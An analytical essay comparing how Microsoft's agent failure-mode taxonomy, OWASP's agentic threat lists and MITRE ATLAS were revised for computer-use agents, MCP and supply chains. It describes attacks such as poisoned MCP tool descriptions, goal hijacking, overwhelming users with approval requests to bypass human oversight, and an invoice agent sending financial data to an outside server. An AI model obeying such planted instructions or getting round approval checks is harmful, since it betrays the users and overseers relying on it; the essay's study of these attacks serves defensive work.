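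An attacker can manipulate a computer-use agent with on-screen content that looks harmless to a person. According to Microsoft, this failure has "no meaningful precedent" in the 2025 version of its taxonomy. That seems overstated, because the older category of cross-domain prompt injection covers instructions in any data source an agent takes in, and a screen is a data source. Someone classifying incidents in 2025 could have put most visual attacks in that category. A misleading button with no instructions might fit neither category, because Microsoft defines visual attacks as content that carries instructions for the agent.

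Supply chain compromise involves the plugins, MCP servers and prompt templates that agents get from outside suppliers. A compromised component can change an agent's behaviour through instructions in ordinary language, without malicious code. Microsoft considers this attack surface new because agents did not previously read tool definitions from outside registries. The 2025 category of function compromise already covered tools that attackers had tampered with, but its sample scenario involved altered code.

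That older category also covered some attacks through MCP. Its definition includes attacks that exploit either an agent's call to a tool or the tool's response. Microsoft explains that this wording predated standardisation around MCP, and its new category lists four kinds of attack:

- poisoned tool descriptions
- instructions injected by a server
- a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of trusted ones
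- abuse of the trust that the protocol assumes

Instructions in a server's response would have fit the old definition, but a poisoned tool description fits it less well because the agent reads the description before it calls the tool. However, the new categories overlap, since a poisoned description from an outside registry could count as either MCP abuse or supply chain compromise.

Microsoft added goal hijacking because it decided that its agent compromise category had not clearly separated how an attacker gains control from what the attacker wants the agent to pursue. The new category didn't depend on any new product. It covers instructions that look like part of the task but quietly change the agent's final goal without fully taking over the agent. Under the 2025 version, a coder would probably have recorded such a case as agent compromise and counted it as covered.

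Trust escalation and session contamination also refine existing categories. Agent impersonation originally meant that an attacker introduced a new agent posing as an existing one. Trust escalation covers a compromised agent already in the system that claims a false identity or more authority than it has, when the agent assigning tasks doesn't check the claim. Memory poisoning concerns content that a system stores and later recalls, whereas session contamination covers material that enters early in a long session and biases later steps, even though no single step looks wrong.

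Capability disclosure is different because chatbots were already revealing their hidden instructions before agents were common. Bryan and colleagues excluded failures that agents inherit from their models, unless agents add something new. Microsoft now considers this failure more important, arguing that agents do add something new because details of an agent's tools and approval rules can help an attacker plan the next step.

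Only three of the seven additions are due in large part to a new surface or standard. The other four correct or extend the list and could have been included in 2025.

### What a year of red teaming found

Microsoft's red teamers succeeded mostly through failures already in the taxonomy. They bypassed human approval most consistently, and they often saw cross-domain prompt injection and memory poisoning. The 2025 version described one of the methods they later used, in which a user receives so many approval requests that the user approves a harmful action.

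Two of the new categories, session contamination and capability disclosure, also feature prominently in the findings, but visual attacks and MCP abuse do not. Microsoft still wants testing for visual attacks to be mandatory for agents that handle live data. Perhaps few of the tested systems operated a screen, or perhaps Microsoft left these results out of its summary. In either case, the seven new categories could account for a small share of the failures the team found.

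All seven additions are security failures, probably because Microsoft looked for them by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break systems. Red teamers would be unlikely to discover, for example, that a company's staff had forgotten how to keep its accounts after years of leaving them to an agent, a risk that Bryan and colleagues had identified by other means. The lack of new safety categories is therefore only weak evidence that the original 11 were enough.

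Whether a finding becomes a category also depends on the editors' judgment. Microsoft found that session contamination and incremental escalation, in which a series of small steps adds up to a harmful action, were both highly effective and hard to detect. It made session contamination a category but treated incremental escalation as a way of bypassing human approval.

### OWASP's threat list and Top 10

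OWASP's first list of threats to agents, from February 2025, had 15 entries, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*. The revised list in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (December 2025) has 17. The two additions cover supply chain compromise and abuse of protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents.

OWASP also widened an existing threat, a change that a count of entries would not reveal. The ninth entry now includes "agent identity compromise", such as the theft of an agent's own credentials. *Agent Security*, by securedgenai, summarizes the earlier version of that entry as only identity spoofing and impersonation.

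OWASP's descriptions of the two new threats don't cite particular incidents. Its taxonomy draws on academic research, industry work and earlier lists, so the additions seem to rest mainly on expert judgement.

Experts have changed their minds more than once about where supply-chain attacks belong. A draft list of agent risks indexed by Ecosyste.ms, with its first version planned for January 2025, already included attacks on an agent's supply chain. OWASP's February list had no such entry. The December document adds one, but it still contains a passage, presumably left over from the earlier version, in which OWASP explains that it has not introduced a new threat for supply chains because its list for language-model applications already covers them. The risk was familiar throughout, but the editors disagreed about which list should contain it.

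Comparing OWASP's list with Microsoft's additions shows that a category can be new to one taxonomy and old in another.

| Microsoft's addition, June 2026 | Closest OWASP threat | On OWASP's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | February 2025 |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | February 2025 |
| Session context contamination | Memory poisoning (partial match) | February 2025 |
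| MCP and plugin abuse | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | December 2025 |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Supply chain compromise | December 2025 |
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | None specific to screens | – |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | None specific to disclosure | – |

Bryan and colleagues list OWASP's document as related work, so they could have adopted goal manipulation as a category in April 2025. They may have thought that agent compromise covered it. Microsoft's later addition of goal hijacking is therefore better evidence that it changed its mind than that a new kind of failure had appeared.

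The OWASP Agentic Top 10 also came out in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and a review board that included representatives of the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. The list is a separate selection of risks, so the drop from 17 threats to ten categories doesn't mean OWASP rejected seven of them. It has no category devoted to protocols, although the other list OWASP published that month does. Under the rules Kumar and colleagues wrote for applying the Top 10, a hostile or compromised MCP server counts as a supply chain vulnerability.

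Neither list has a category for computer use, although the threat document mentions OpenAI's computer-using agent. A coder could still place many visual attacks under "agent goal hijack", which covers any attacker-supplied content that redirects an agent.

Microsoft's and OWASP's lists do not independently confirm each other. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that the company's AI Red Team helped shape the Top 10, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft's failure modes cite OWASP's earlier work.

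OWASP also has a separate MCP Top 10, which divides the risks of one protocol into ten categories, while its general threat list has a single entry for protocol abuse. The number of categories for a new surface therefore depends partly on how closely the editors choose to examine it.

### Agent techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entries are usually narrower than Microsoft's failure modes, because they describe individual steps in an attack, such as finding out which tools an agent has. In autumn 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques, mostly concerning agents and the data they use. The additions include poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and using its tools to extract data.

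MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which could include the misuse of a tool that works properly. The old name implied that an attacker had tampered with a plugin. As with Microsoft's category for function compromise, the original wording had become too narrow for agents' tools, but here the number of techniques stayed the same.

Two of the new sub-techniques resemble categories that Microsoft added months later. Poisoning the context of a single thread is much like the session contamination category, and discovering an agent's tool definitions is part of the capability disclosure category.

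Research demonstrations prompted many of these additions. MITRE developed the new agent techniques with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. Zenity based its own collection of attack techniques on its research and other published work. In one of its case studies, an attacker manipulates Microsoft 365 Copilot into giving a user false bank details for a supplier. Zenity Labs says this attack led to several new ATLAS techniques.

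MITRE now labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it:

- A "feasible" technique has worked in research.
- A "demonstrated" technique has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- A "realized" technique has featured in a real attack.

These labels would be useful in any taxonomy that mixes predictions with experience, as Microsoft's did in 2025. But they don't necessarily show why MITRE added a technique. If researchers demonstrate a technique and a criminal uses it a year later, the current label will record only the criminal's attack.

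The first ATLAS update of 2026 added attacks through AI service APIs and the theft of credentials from agents' tools, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *MITRE ATLAS and Agentic AI Security*. The update also added clickbait attacks on agentic browsers, which lure an agent into interacting with harmful web content. The clickbait entry is probably the closest in ATLAS to Microsoft's category for visual attacks.

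Real incidents have also influenced taxonomies. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework whose sudden popularity in January 2026 was one of Microsoft's reasons for revising its taxonomy. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents onto ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers rely on most. As the title indicates, the investigation also found new techniques. However, Sundar doesn't state how many incidents MITRE examined or how many needed a new technique.

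### Why revisions don't give a new-category rate

The growth of each scheme is easy to calculate but hard to interpret.

| Scheme | Earlier version | Later version | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft failure modes | 27 (April 2025) | 34 if none were dropped (June 2026) | 26% |
| OWASP threats | 15 (February 2025) | 17 (December 2025) | 13% |
| MITRE ATLAS techniques | 66 (autumn 2025) | 84 (November 2025) | 27% |

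The later ATLAS figure comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. None of these percentages is a new-category rate, because they count categories, not cases. For example, ATLAS gained 18 techniques while its collection of case studies grew by nine, from 33 to 42, so dividing new techniques by new case studies would give a "rate" of 200%.

Microsoft doesn't report how many failures its red team found or how many led to each new category, so its list of seven additions doesn't show what share of failures needed a new category. If the red team found 500 failures and three supported each addition, 21 findings, or about 4%, would belong to new categories. If 30 supported each addition, 42% would. The share that needed a new category could be lower in both cases, because some of those findings would also have fit an older one.

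Microsoft reports that researchers and companies published 99 software vulnerabilities related to MCP in 2025. It also reports that a security audit of OpenClaw found 512 vulnerabilities, and that OpenClaw's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. These figures show that the new products were often insecure, but many of the problems were probably familiar. For example, some of the plugins stole login details while posing as trading bots. Microsoft's older category of "function compromise and malicious functions" would easily cover them.

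None of the three organisations, in describing these revisions, reports what share of incidents on each surface needed a new category. Kumar and colleagues come closer to having the data, because they label their records with 12 surfaces, including MCP servers and computer-use agents, but they report OWASP coverage only for the registry as a whole. Every in-scope record has an OWASP category, so the share needing a new one would be 0% on every surface.

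Researchers could use the same records for a better test. Coders who had not seen the 2026 additions could classify the records disclosed after April 2025 under Microsoft's original 27 categories, with a "does not fit" option. Suppose 8 of 40 records on computer-use agents (20%) didn't fit, compared with 2 of 40 on coding agents (5%). That difference would be more direct evidence about how well the original categories cover computer use than any of the published revisions.

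### New routes and familiar harms

One could object that computer use and MCP haven't created new harms. They give attackers new routes, but the victims still lose data, money or control of their systems. Microsoft partly supports this view when it explains that computer use exposes language models to attacks that previously targeted people. Wang and colleagues found that all 12 of their failure types occur at both levels of autonomy, which also fits this view, although they wrote the definitions with both levels in mind.

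Microsoft's taxonomy supports the same conclusion. Besides failure modes, Bryan and colleagues list eight effects of failure, such as "agent action abuse", in which an attacker uses an agent's abilities for a malicious task. Microsoft's 2026 announcement adds seven failure modes but no effects, and most of the new modes would lead to one of the original eight effects.

Zenity, by contrast, argues that autonomy fundamentally changes what attackers can target, including an agent's tools, its credentials and the decisions it makes while running. Defenders have to protect each of these, even if the resulting loss is of a familiar kind.

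A single case can support both views. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports that on June 30, 2026, Microsoft published guidance on poisoned MCP tool descriptions. Microsoft illustrates the attack with a scenario, not a documented incident, in which a company has approved an outside tool for an agent that handles invoices. Someone later alters the tool's description. The agent treats the new text as legitimate instructions and sends financial data to the outside server during what looks like normal work.

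| Level | Category for this case | New in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of confidential business data | No |
| Effect | Agent action abuse | No |
| Broad failure mode | Cross-domain prompt injection | No |
| Specific failure mode | MCP and plugin abuse | Yes |

An insurer that records losses would not need a new category here, but a test designer probably would. In the InjecAgent benchmark, every planted instruction arrives in a tool's response, so none of its cases tests whether an agent will obey a poisoned tool description. An agent could therefore pass the whole benchmark and still be vulnerable to the attack on the invoices. Kumar and colleagues also found that the benchmark's cases correspond to only three of their 12 surfaces: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

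The new category also helps security teams choose safeguards. Microsoft recommends fixing the version of each outside tool definition and monitoring it for changes. This could catch a description altered after a company approved the tool, but not a malicious instruction on a web page. Both attacks count as cross-domain prompt injection, so a security team could not tell from that broad category alone which safeguard it needed.

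The case for a separate category is weaker for visual attacks, at least on these grounds. None of the four groups of new safeguards in Microsoft's announcement is specific to screens, and Bryan and colleagues had already recommended limiting which parts of a user interface an agent can operate. Visual attacks still need their own tests, because a text-only test suite can't show how an agent responds to an instruction hidden in an image.
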